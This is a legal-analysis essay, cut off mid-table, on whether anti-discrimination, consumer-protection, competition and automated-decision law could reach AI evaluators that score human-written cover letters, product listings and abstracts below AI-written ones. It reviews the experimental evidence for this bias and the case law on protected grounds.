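# Could existing anti-discrimination law reach AI systems that disfavor human-written text?

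## The problem and the kinds of law that might apply

AI–AI bias is a language model's tendency to prefer options presented in AI-written text over comparable options presented in human-written text. It matters because organisations now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score, rank or choose among texts that people send in. About 90 percent of employers use AI to some extent in hiring, according to Stanford University (2026), and shoppers and researchers use it to narrow down products and papers. In most of these settings, the model has only a description of the candidate or product, so the wording can change which one it chooses.

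The problem takes its name from *AI–AI bias* (2025), by Laurito, Davis and colleagues. They gave models pairs of texts about the same consumer product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written text more often than human judges did. Laurito and colleagues warn of discrimination against "humans as a class" and of what they call a gate tax, the cost of the AI writing help people need to avoid being marked down by an AI evaluator. People who cannot or will not pay it lose the job or the sale.

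Self-preference is a narrower tendency, in which a model favors text that it wrote itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, report it in résumé screening. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed data from Laurito and colleagues and found a general preference for AI text, but no detectable additional preference for a model's own. A job applicant can use any decent chatbot if all evaluators favor all AI prose, but if each evaluator favors its own, the applicant has to guess which model the employer runs, and the benefit goes to users of one company's product.

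People who lose out to AI-written text are an unusual group for anti-discrimination law because they are defined by how they produce text rather than by race, sex or age, and any of them could leave the group by using a chatbot. But Laurito and colleagues could not tell whether the models respond to machine style itself or to traces of class, race or nationality that appear in human prose and are missing from machine prose. If the second explanation is even partly right, the group overlaps with groups that the law already protects.

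### From human-written to AI-written

Human-written text is text that someone composed without a language model. In AI-written text, the model supplied the wording, perhaps from a list of facts or a one-line request. In AI-assisted text, a person and a model both contributed words, and much everyday writing is now of this kind.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, try to measure this scale with an "edit ratio". They count the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a person's original into the edited version, then divide by the length of the longer text. An untouched original scores 0, and they assign 1 to text that a model generated from scratch.

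However, a single score for the amount of AI editing can be the same for very different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits this amount, S, into scope Q, the proportion of words affected, and intensity M, the average size of the change to those words, so that S = Q × M. In a 200-word cover letter, if a model lightly adjusts 80 words, at an intensity of 0.25, then Q = 0.4 and S = 0.1. If it instead leaves 180 words alone and adds 20 new ones, at the maximum intensity of 1, then Q = 0.1 and S is again 0.1. Most people would call the first letter "corrected" and the second "partly written by AI".

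Light machine editing also changes text in different ways from full generation, not just to a lesser degree. Shan and colleagues found that fully generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and a more even spread of words. Edited text showed only a small rise in variety, and its words were spread less evenly than in the original. Laurito and colleagues compared only wholly human text with wholly machine-written text, so we can't assume from their results that a half-edited letter suffers half the penalty. Any legal rule that protects "human-written text" would also have to define how much machine editing is allowed, including whether text still qualifies if a program fixed only the commas.

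### Three cases

An AI intermediary is an AI system that screens, ranks or chooses among people's offers or applications on someone else's behalf. Up to three firms may be involved. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells a tool built on that model, and the deployer uses the tool. For example, the campaign group Privacy International tested the recruitment platform Talenteria in early 2026 for *Humanless Resources*, its investigation of AI recruitment software. Talenteria (2026) replied that it scores candidates with OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models, which makes OpenAI the developer, Talenteria the vendor and each employer a deployer. Some customers connect their own OpenAI account and pick the model themselves, so these roles can overlap.

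Three invented people, each of whom writes without AI, show how the roles fall in different markets.

An applicant for a purchasing clerk job at a hospital writes the cover letter unaided. Several hundred others apply, many with a chatbot's help. The hospital's screening software scores every letter out of ten and rejects any under six before a recruiter opens it, including this applicant's, which scores 5.5. The threshold is realistic, as Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes setting such a rule in Talenteria's software.

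A seller refurbishes sewing machines and writes short, plain online listings for them. A shopper asks an AI assistant for a reliable machine under a certain price. The assistant compares the seller's listing with a rival's AI-written one for the same model in the same condition, and recommends the rival's.

A scholar has published a paper on soil chemistry with an abstract in their own words. A team writing a review of the field uses an AI tool to rank 400 abstracts and reads the top 60. The tool ranks the scholar's paper 85th, so the team doesn't read it.

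| Case | Developer | Vendor | Deployer | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | AI company whose model scores the letters | Recruitment-software firm | The hospital | The applicant; also the hospital, if it misses the better clerk |
| Seller | AI company whose model runs the assistant | The same company, or a firm that sells assistants to shops | Whoever offers the assistant to shoppers: the chatbot's operator or an online shop | The seller; also the shopper, if the rival's machine is the worse buy |
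| Scholar | AI company whose model ranks the abstracts | Literature-search firm | The review team or its university | The scholar; also readers of a review that left out relevant work |

The applicant's case has the clearest chain of responsible parties, and each has a clear incentive to blame the next. Talenteria's reply stressed that employers "remain responsible for their recruitment process and decisions". Some vendors go further. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026), a legal commentary, reports that the UK data protection regulator's audits found providers repeatedly classifying themselves as "processors", firms that merely handle data on a customer's instructions, and pushing obligations onto customers through vague or incomplete contracts. The vendor's role matters because one vendor can serve many employers. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and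 systemic rejection* describes a study of real hiring recommendations in which people who applied to several positions screened by the same vendor were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if the companies had decided independently. The tools in that study used games, so the finding isn't direct evidence about cover letters, but the same mechanism applies. If the evaluator behind the hospital's software marks down prose written without AI, it will also put the applicant at a disadvantage at other hospitals that use it.

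The seller's case is less settled because the industry itself is unsettled. *The Race to Own AI Shopping* (Roggio, 2026) asks whether shoppers will mostly use AI on outside platforms or on merchants' own sites. On an outside platform, one company may be developer, vendor and deployer at once. On a merchant's site, the shop is the deployer and may have bought the assistant from another company. Sellers are already adapting, and a companion article, *Test Your Products for AI Discovery* (Roggio, 2026), advises them on getting an AI system to recommend their products. How much a lost recommendation harms a seller depends on how closely shoppers follow the assistant's suggestions. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most shoppers still verify those suggestions before buying, especially for expensive or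 health-related purchases. This helps the seller somewhat, but shoppers can check only the products the assistant suggested.

The scholar loses a reader and perhaps a citation, but no wage or sale, at least not directly. Universities do consider citations when they hire and promote. This is also the case where a human reader might have had the same preference. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment on AI help with scientific writing, found that academic authors rated AI-generated abstracts as somewhat more readable than human-written ones. The scholar would have to explain why a ranking that rewards readable abstracts is a wrong at all.

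### Four bodies of law

Four bodies of law deal with people who are disadvantaged by someone else's choice or power. Legislators wrote each to address a different wrong.

Anti-discrimination law grew out of the exclusion of whole groups from work, housing and public life. It forbids unequal treatment based on listed traits, called protected grounds, such as race, sex, age or religion. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin in employment, and later statutes added age (from 40 up) and disability. The UK's Equality Act 2010 names nine "protected characteristics", and EU directives have their own, shorter list. Employers may generally make arbitrary choices on grounds outside these lists. Laurito and colleagues use a scientific definition that has no list and counts as discrimination any consequential pattern of choice that follows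 a candidate's identity rather than anything relevant to the choice.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected ground, as when a manager rejects applicants because they are women. European lawyers call it direct discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others and is not justified. The closest European equivalent is indirect discrimination. The American doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had long kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It then required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for better jobs. These rules applied to everyone but excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Supreme Court held the rules unlawful regardless of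 the company's intent.

Since 1978, US agencies have used the four-fifths rule to spot possible disparate impact. This rule of thumb compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and treats a rate below 80 percent of the highest as a sign of disparate impact, though not proof of a violation. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, which falls below the threshold. Often the neutral practice works through a proxy, a factor that stands in for the protected trait. The State Bar of California's *COAF Diversity Brief February 2026* gives zip codes and degree fields as examples. Proxies can be hard to identify even with data. A researcher who studied hiring games told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that many Black and Asian applicants fared worse on them. The researcher could only guess,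 without causal evidence, that the games were picking up behaviours that act as proxies for race.

**Consumer protection law** targets traders who cheat or take advantage of customers. In the United States, it developed separately from competition law because rules against unfair competition did not adequately protect consumers. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to police unfair competition between businesses. In 1931, the Commission lost a Supreme Court case against the maker of a quack slimming remedy because it had not shown harm to any competitor, even though customers had been misled. Congress responded in 1938 by banning "unfair or deceptive" practices without requiring harm to competitors. A deceptive practice is a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. An unfair practice causes substantial injury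 that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, whether or not it involves a falsehood. A standard example is a phone company adding unauthorised charges to customers' bills. EU and UK law likewise forbid traders to mislead consumers or to distort their decisions by improper means.

**Competition law** is older still. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to curb the trusts, combinations of companies that controlled whole industries such as oil and sugar. The central concept is market power, roughly a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing much business. Having market power is lawful, but using it to shut out rivals may be illegal. The rules protect the competitive process more than any particular firm that loses out. One suspect use of market power is self-preferencing, in which a firm favors its own products in a ranking or choice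 it controls. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own comparison-shopping service prominently in search results while demoting competing services, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Self-preferencing is different from a model's self-preference, which is a statistical leaning that can exist even if the model's developer has no market power and earns nothing from the result.

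**Rules on automated decisions** are meant to protect people from being judged by a machine without human oversight. France passed such a law in 1978. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that a system makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. When the regulation allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome. A complaint under these rules concerns how the decision was made, so the person doesn't need to belong to any particular group.

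Much depends on what counts as a decision. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a decision follows from some consideration or analysis of the candidate's information. A yes-or-no question that filters out people without the right to work in the country doesn't count, because it only enforces a fixed rule. A 2025 statute loosened the UK's version of the rules. The ICO explains that the old limits on when an organisation may automate such decisions now apply only where the processing relies on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The EU has added rules that apply before anyone has been turned down. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for recruiting and selecting candidates as "high-risk", as *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes,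 and this classification imposes duties on the firms that build such systems and the employers that use them.

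## What the experiments show, and what they leave unproved

Anyone who brings a claim over AI–AI bias first has to prove that the bias occurs. Almost all the evidence comes from controlled experiments, not from records of real hiring or sales. Most of these experiments pair a human-written text with an AI-written text about the same thing, so a consistent preference for one has to come from the text rather than from what it describes.

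### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote competing versions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list. For papers, the model read the full text without its abstract and was told to roughly match the original abstract's length, because it otherwise wrote two to three times as much. For films, the model received only the title and year, so it relied on what it had learned about the film in training. The human and AI film summaries could therefore differ in content as well as style.

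The same five models then compared each pair twice, once in each order, and recommended one of the two items. For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, chose between pairs without knowing which text came from a model. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the AI-written text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-4's text: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by people |
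|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models chose AI text more often than people did. That gap is 53 percentage points for product descriptions written by GPT-4, 17 points for its papers and 12 for its film summaries. There is no gap for film summaries written by GPT-3.5. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence of bias against people who write product descriptions than against people who write scientific papers.

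The human comparison relies on six research assistants per category, recruited through an online job board. They can't represent shoppers or academics, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. The measured gap between AI and human preferences depends on these assistants' choices. If a larger group of people had picked GPT-4's abstracts 70 percent of the time instead of 61, the gap for papers would have been 8 points instead of 17.

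Models also tend to pick whichever text comes first. GPT-4 did so in 73 percent of its film choices. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this tendency can't create a preference for AI text, but it can hide one by pulling the results toward 50 percent. A model that takes the first text 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks the AI text nine times out of ten, would choose the AI text only 58 percent of the time overall. Żatuchin reanalyzed the stored results and found that some models favored the second text instead, and that in the median run, order alone decided 40 percent of the items.

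All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin cautions that the finding covers only them, not their successors. In the reanalysis, the five largely agreed, each choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Averaged over all three kinds of text, models picked their own writing only 1.9 points more often than the other results predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true premium of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that whether models share preferences bears on that business, but the calculation uses public counts, so anyone can check it.

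### Résumés and cover letters

Xu and colleagues studied the question in hiring, using 2,245 real résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each rewrote the short summary at the top of each résumé and left the rest unchanged. A model acting as evaluator then compared two summaries of the same candidate, one written by a person and one it had written itself, and chose the stronger one.

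The paper's figures differ between versions, so anyone who cites it in court should say which one they used. The October 2025 abstract reports self-preference rates of 68 to 92 percent. The latest version, from June 2026, reports 67 to 82 percent for the larger models, after adjusting for text features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The figures below come from the latest version.

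Each of these percentages is the probability that an evaluator picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the person's. GPT-4o's 82 percent therefore means that it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the person's nine times. Small models showed a much weaker preference for their own summaries, and the smallest showed none.

The main test can't separate self-preference from a general preference for AI text, because the evaluator's own summary was the only AI-written option. When Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summaries and those of other models, the pattern was weak and mixed. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of two rivals, by 12 and 15.5 percent, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. With human ratings as the measure of quality, none of the three models they compared showed a statistically significant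 preference for its own summaries. Most of the effect therefore looks like the shared preference that Żatuchin describes.

Xu and colleagues also had models polish a person's summary instead of writing a new one. The preference was weaker but still present. Their regression coefficients imply that it fell from 82 to about 49 percent for GPT-4o, and from 79 to about 69 percent for Llama 3.3. Light editing is enough to gain a good part of the advantage, at least when the same model does the editing and the evaluating.

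To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers gave AI evaluators pools of ten summaries in 24 occupations. Each pool described five candidates twice, once in a person's words and once in the evaluator's, and the evaluator picked four summaries. An unbiased evaluator would pick two of each kind on average. Candidates with the evaluator's wording were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

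Two simple fixes reduced the bias. Instructing the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé cut Llama 3.3's bias from 79 to 30 percent, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. Putting the evaluator on a panel with two small models and letting the majority decide brought the bias of all three evaluators down to between 23 and 30 percent. The claim that the bias can fall by more than half therefore holds for the panel, but the instruction achieved this in only one of the three models. Neither the source of a summary nor its measured style explained much of the small models' choices, so part of the panel's improvement may come from adding two nearly random votes. An employer would want to know whether the panel still picks the better candidate.

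*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and examined whether it matters which AI applicants use when they all use one. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. They scored each application four times in each condition, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

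Letters from the two models small enough to run on a laptop did worst, whether or not the evaluator also saw the CV. Pagan and colleagues included these models to represent applicants who can't pay for a subscription, though many such people presumably use a free chatbot instead. To test whether the difference could change who gets an interview, the researchers ranked the candidates for each job by CV alone and split them into a stronger and a weaker group of 25. In the worst pairing, the stronger group had letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a laptop model, and the weaker group had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. In that case, 1.8 more of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places than when everyone used the same model.

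All of these letters were AI-written, so the study doesn't measure the penalty on human text. Pagan and colleagues infer that their estimates are "almost certainly lower bounds" because earlier experiments found larger gaps for people who write without AI. But those experiments used older models and, in the hiring case, evaluators that saw only a short summary. Their own results are also a reason for caution, since the evaluators' preferences among writers shrank a good deal when the CV was included.

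### When models favor human writing

Some experiments find no preference for AI text, or a preference for human text. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the human and AI labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

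| Who chose | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models had no preference, and people favored the AI text slightly more than the models did, so AI–AI bias in this task would be slightly negative by Laurito and colleagues' measure. With labels, both groups' preferences shifted toward whichever text was labeled human, and the models' shift was two and a half times as large.

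A defendant could cite this study to argue that language models don't consistently disfavor human writing. The labelled results don't help that argument much, because cover letters and product listings rarely say whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model can favor machine-style text when the source is unlabelled and rate the same text lower when a label reveals it. The unlabelled result is harder for a claimant to answer. The task was unusual because it compared GPT-4's writing with a celebrated author's and asked about the writing itself, not about a product or candidate it described. Still, the result suggests that the preference depends on the kind of text and the question put to the model.

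Labels don't always favor people either. Saraf and colleagues, whose work Pagan and colleagues cite, found that attaching a model's name to a text could shift preferences by up to 50 percent. They also found that Gemini favored text falsely credited to its competitor Claude.

An applicant's stated attitude to AI can also matter, separately from whether a person or an AI wrote the application. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models compared versions of a résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models ranked the skeptical version last, although it was professional in tone and stressed checking and human oversight. The effect was small compared with that of real differences in qualifications. An applicant who avoids chatbots on principle and says so could therefore be at a slight disadvantage both for that opinion and for submitting human-written text.

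### Is it bias or better writing?

A defendant would probably argue that the AI-written text was better. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the original study, later ran an exchange on this point. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that their human texts were not weak, since online sellers often hire professionals to write descriptions and academics work hard on their abstracts. They also asked what "effective" writing means. If it means writing that persuades people, then people's choices are the standard, and the models favored AI text much more often than people did. If it means writing that persuades models, then calling AI text more effective only restates the bias.

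This is a good argument, but it needs reliable human ratings, and so far the panels have been small, though their results mostly agree. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated unlabelled human and AI stories much alike, with the AI stories ahead on only two of eleven measures. The model that rated the same stories strongly favored the AI ones and gave all of them perfect marks on several measures, including originality. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of scientific peer review, found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched human-written ones. Human annotators who compared the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10. Xu and colleagues found that models chose their own summaries even where human annotators thought the human-written one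 was better. Those annotators came from an online research panel, and a court might give more weight to experienced recruiters.

Other evidence suggests that quality explains part of the preference. The research assistants also picked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries more than half the time. Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of each cover letter and found that evaluators gave the most credit for closeness in meaning to the job advertisement, followed by readability, both of which a careers adviser would recommend. The measured features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did (0.910 against 0.911, where 1 would be all of it), which leaves little for a hidden signature that evaluators recognise to explain. But every evaluator also gave higher scores to longer words and longer letters, which are harder to defend as signs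 of a good application.

Even a better letter doesn't necessarily come from a better candidate. The experiments hold the candidate fixed, so any extra points for style don't reflect anything the employer wants, unless the job involves writing. In real applications, a good letter used to be evidence about the candidate because it took effort and skill to produce. Galdin and Silbert, in a study of the Freelancer.com marketplace that Pagan and colleagues cite, found that widespread AI use destroyed much of this information and that employers hired high-ability workers 19 percent less often as a result. The hospital could fairly say that the AI-written letters were clearer, but that wouldn't show that their senders would make better purchasing clerks. Disparate-impact law has a separate test for whether a real difference in quality excuses the practice.

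### Does it happen in the tool actually used?

None of these experiments tested a finished product that a hospital, shop or university might buy. The researchers called the models directly with their own prompts, and small changes in the setup greatly changed the results. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine models when it saw only cover letters and the least biased when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 became the most biased once CVs were included. A vendor could cite either result, depending on how its software works.

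The instability goes beyond AI-written text. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested 102 invented candidates, each with a résumé in five forms that gave the same facts: plain bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a layout with errors like those introduced by file conversion. Six small open models scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao then checked whether the same candidate still came out ahead when both résumés in a pair changed form in the same way. Depending on the model, the result changed in 29 to 46 percent of comparisons. For the one model whose results they broke down by type of change, AI polish altered 40 percent of results and layout errors altered 47 percent.

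Since both candidates got the same treatment, these reversals aren't a penalty on human writing. In court, a vendor might argue that apparent bias against an applicant was only noise, and the applicant might reply that a tool this unstable isn't measuring ability. Chen and Xiao also found that Llama-3.1-8B ranked the stronger candidate higher 78 percent of the time, up from 62 percent, when they used the prompt format its developer had designed it for.

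A claimant can argue that results for one model apply to others because models have similar preferences. Żatuchin's reanalysis supports this for older models. It also cites work by Wu and colleagues on AI search engines, which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84 percent of their preferences about web content. But similar preferences among models don't establish how a particular product behaves. Talenteria's software, for example, runs on the GPT-5 family. Pagan and colleagues tested two members of that family as evaluators, but only on AI-written letters. The published evidence covers either GPT-5 models or human-written text, but not the two together, so it doesn't directly address an applicant who wrote a letter unaided and was scored by such a tool.

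The direct way to fill this gap is to run matched human-written and AI-written letters through the actual software, with the employer's own settings. An outsider usually can't do that without the vendor's or employer's cooperation. Even then, one test may not be enough, because an opposing expert could point to evidence that results sometimes vary between runs. In the data from Laurito and colleagues, repeated runs of the same test usually agreed to within about one percentage point, but in one case GPT-3.5 chose the AI-written film summaries 54, 66 and 70 percent of the time in three runs.

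### Does it change outcomes?

The applicant for the clerk's job scored 5.5 and needed a 6. When evaluators saw only a cover letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored on average 0.45 points above the mean for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below it. The choice of writing tool alone therefore made a difference of almost one point, well over the half point the applicant lacked. When the evaluators also had the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Software that scores the letter by itself, as the hospital's does, is therefore riskier for applicants than software that reads the whole application. Pagan and colleagues didn't include any human-written letters, so it is unknown where one would fall on this scale.

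It would be even harder to prove that style caused one particular rejection. Even when all candidates used the same writing model, between 7.6 and 9.5 percent of the stronger ones lost their places once letters were added, because scores fluctuate. The worst mismatch between writing models added another 7.3 percentage points. A rejected applicant can't tell from the score whether fluctuation or the mismatch was responsible, though a comparison across thousands of applicants could separate the two effects. The shortlisting advantage that Xu and colleagues report is larger, but their simulation made the effect easy to find because half the entries in each pool used the evaluator's own model and the evaluator saw no work history.

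Evidence from real decisions differs in at least one field. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three leading machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had involved AI. At one of the conferences, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than reviews written without AI did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This apparent AI–AI bias disappeared after controlling for the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

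This weakens the scholar's case but doesn't defeat it. Most of these reviews came from people who used AI as a helper and could overrule it. But Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by AI gave scores so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad. In the scholar's case, no reviewer looks at the abstracts that the tool ranks low. The study does show that a real pattern in the data can look like discrimination but have another cause. Any claimant who relies on outcome statistics will have to rule out other causes.

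For a seller, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) offers a more realistic test than a choice between two texts. An AI shopping agent picks one of eight products on a mock shopping page 200 times, with the positions shuffled each time. A second model then rewrites one product's description without inventing features, and the agent shops another 200 times. The change in that product's share of purchases measures how much the new description affects sales. However, the rewriting model also receives information on how well each competitor is selling and instructions to appeal to the AI buyer, so a gain could come from this targeting and not from AI prose as such. To prove bias toward AI-written text this way, the seller would also need to test a description written by a person with the same information and goal.

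## Is writing without AI a protected ground?

The hospital's applicant could most directly claim disparate treatment, arguing that the hospital treated them worse because they wrote their own letter. This argument has three premises.

1. The evaluator scores human-written text below comparable AI-written text.
2. Scoring a person's text lower amounts to treating that person worse.
3. The reason for the worse treatment is a ground that the law protects.

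The experiments support the premise about scores as a general tendency, but not for any particular product. The other two premises depend on each country's law, and the one about protected grounds is the hardest to establish.

### From a low score to worse treatment

When a hospital uses software to score application letters, a low score can lead it to reject the applicant. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section, forbids an employer to "fail or refuse to hire" someone on a listed ground. A hospital couldn't avoid that rule by saying it had rejected only the letter.

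The seller and the scholar have more difficulty because anti-discrimination statutes cover particular relationships. Laws on goods and services mostly protect customers, but the seller is a supplier. Section 1981, an American statute dating from 1866, protects the right to make contracts, but only against race discrimination. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the employment rules to a self-employed video editor who had lost his work for Polish public television, but it left out people who only supply goods. The scholar never applied to the review team for anything. Even if a legislature made authorship a protected ground, only the applicant could clearly use it.

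In American law, a claimant must also show that the protected trait motivated the employer, and the hospital may never have known that its software favored AI prose. British courts are less demanding. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, the same age, got in free. The council meant no harm to men, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because he would have swum free but for his sex. If authorship were a protected ground, an employer who knew nothing of the bias could be liable in Britain and still defeat a disparate-treatment claim under Title VII.

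### The closed lists

Authorship is not a protected ground in US federal, UK or EU anti-discrimination law. In the US, it is not among Title VII's five grounds or those that later federal statutes added, such as genetic information. The UK's nine protected characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The EU divides its grounds among several directives: one covers racial or ethnic origin, others cover sex, and the main employment directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*).

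These lists are closed, so only the legislature can add to them. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) reviews cases in which people asked the EU's Court of Justice to extend them. The court refused to add sickness in *Chacón Navas* (2006) or obesity in *Kaltoft* (2014), except where either amounts to a disability. In *Parris* (2016), a man's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if they had formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, which the law had not allowed them to do in time. He argued that the rule discriminated against him on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation, but the court would not combine two grounds when neither succeeded alone. The court refused these extensions even though the claimants could point to real social disadvantage, so Wachter thinks it unrealistic to expect protection for "video gamers" or "dog owners".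 People who write their own cover letters resemble those groups more than they resemble people with a chronic illness.

The applicant might argue instead that writing without AI is a proxy for a listed ground, such as age. In a disparate-treatment case, courts accept this argument only when the two match very closely. The match was exact in the swimming-pool case, because pension age itself depended on sex. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that firing a man because his pension was about to vest was not in itself age discrimination, although long service and age usually go together. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU court likewise refused to accept country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmische discriminatie in Europa* cites that case as a warning for claims about algorithms. Avoiding chatbots is a much weaker indicator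 of someone's age or origin than a birthplace is. A looser overlap can still matter under disparate impact.

### "Human" as a class

Laurito and colleagues describe the harm as discrimination against humans. A legal claim on that basis would need a comparator, meaning someone outside the class whom the employer treated better or would have treated better. An applicant who used a chatbot and got the interview couldn't be the comparator, because everyone in the pool is human. Courts sometimes use a hypothetical comparator when no real one exists, for example by asking how the employer would have treated a man with the same CV as a female applicant. Here the hypothetical applicant would have to be non-human, and employment law doesn't recognize non-human applicants.

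The phrase fits better in a more speculative scenario that Laurito and colleagues also discuss, in which AI agents trade on their own account and prefer to deal with one another. A person's bid could then lose to one written by an AI. But a contract needs a legal person on each side, so legally, one business would be losing to the company that runs the agent.

Suppose the applicant sends the hospital two applications with the same CV and the same facts, but writes one letter unaided and has a chatbot write the other. The application with the unaided letter scores 5.5 and fails, while the one with the chatbot's letter scores 6.3 and passes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the test for causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. On that test, authorship caused the rejection. But the applicant's race, sex, age and status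 as a human were the same both times, so the cause was something about the letter.

The applicant's lawyer could reasonably answer that the same is true of names. Laurito and colleagues modeled their experiments on a Swedish study in which researchers sent employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. One person could have sent both versions, and the result would still be ethnic discrimination. But a name suggests something about the sender's ethnicity, which is a listed ground, while unaided prose suggests at most that the sender didn't use a chatbot. The two-letter experiment therefore doesn't always rule out discrimination, but the applicant still has to connect the letter's style to a listed trait.

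Some candidates who use AI also lose out. The evaluators that Pagan and colleagues tested agreed fairly well on which AI model had written the best letter for a candidate, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they saw only the letter, they scored GPT-4o-mini's work 0.44 points above average and that of its successor, GPT-5-mini, 0.12 below. A candidate who loses about half a point by picking the newer model has much the same complaint as one who used no model.

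### Lists that courts can extend

Some laws leave room for new grounds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a list "semi-closed" if it names some grounds as examples and adds open wording such as "or other status". A claimant who relies on a new ground then has to show that it resembles the named ones.

| Provision | Test for an unlisted ground | Leading case | Does it bind private firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
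| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | An identifiable characteristic, or "status" | *Carson v UK* (2010): country of residence counts, though the claimants lost | No; claims run against the state |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Open wording ("any ground such as"), with no settled test | *Kaltoft* (2014): no general ban on obesity discrimination at work | On some listed grounds, within the scope of EU law |
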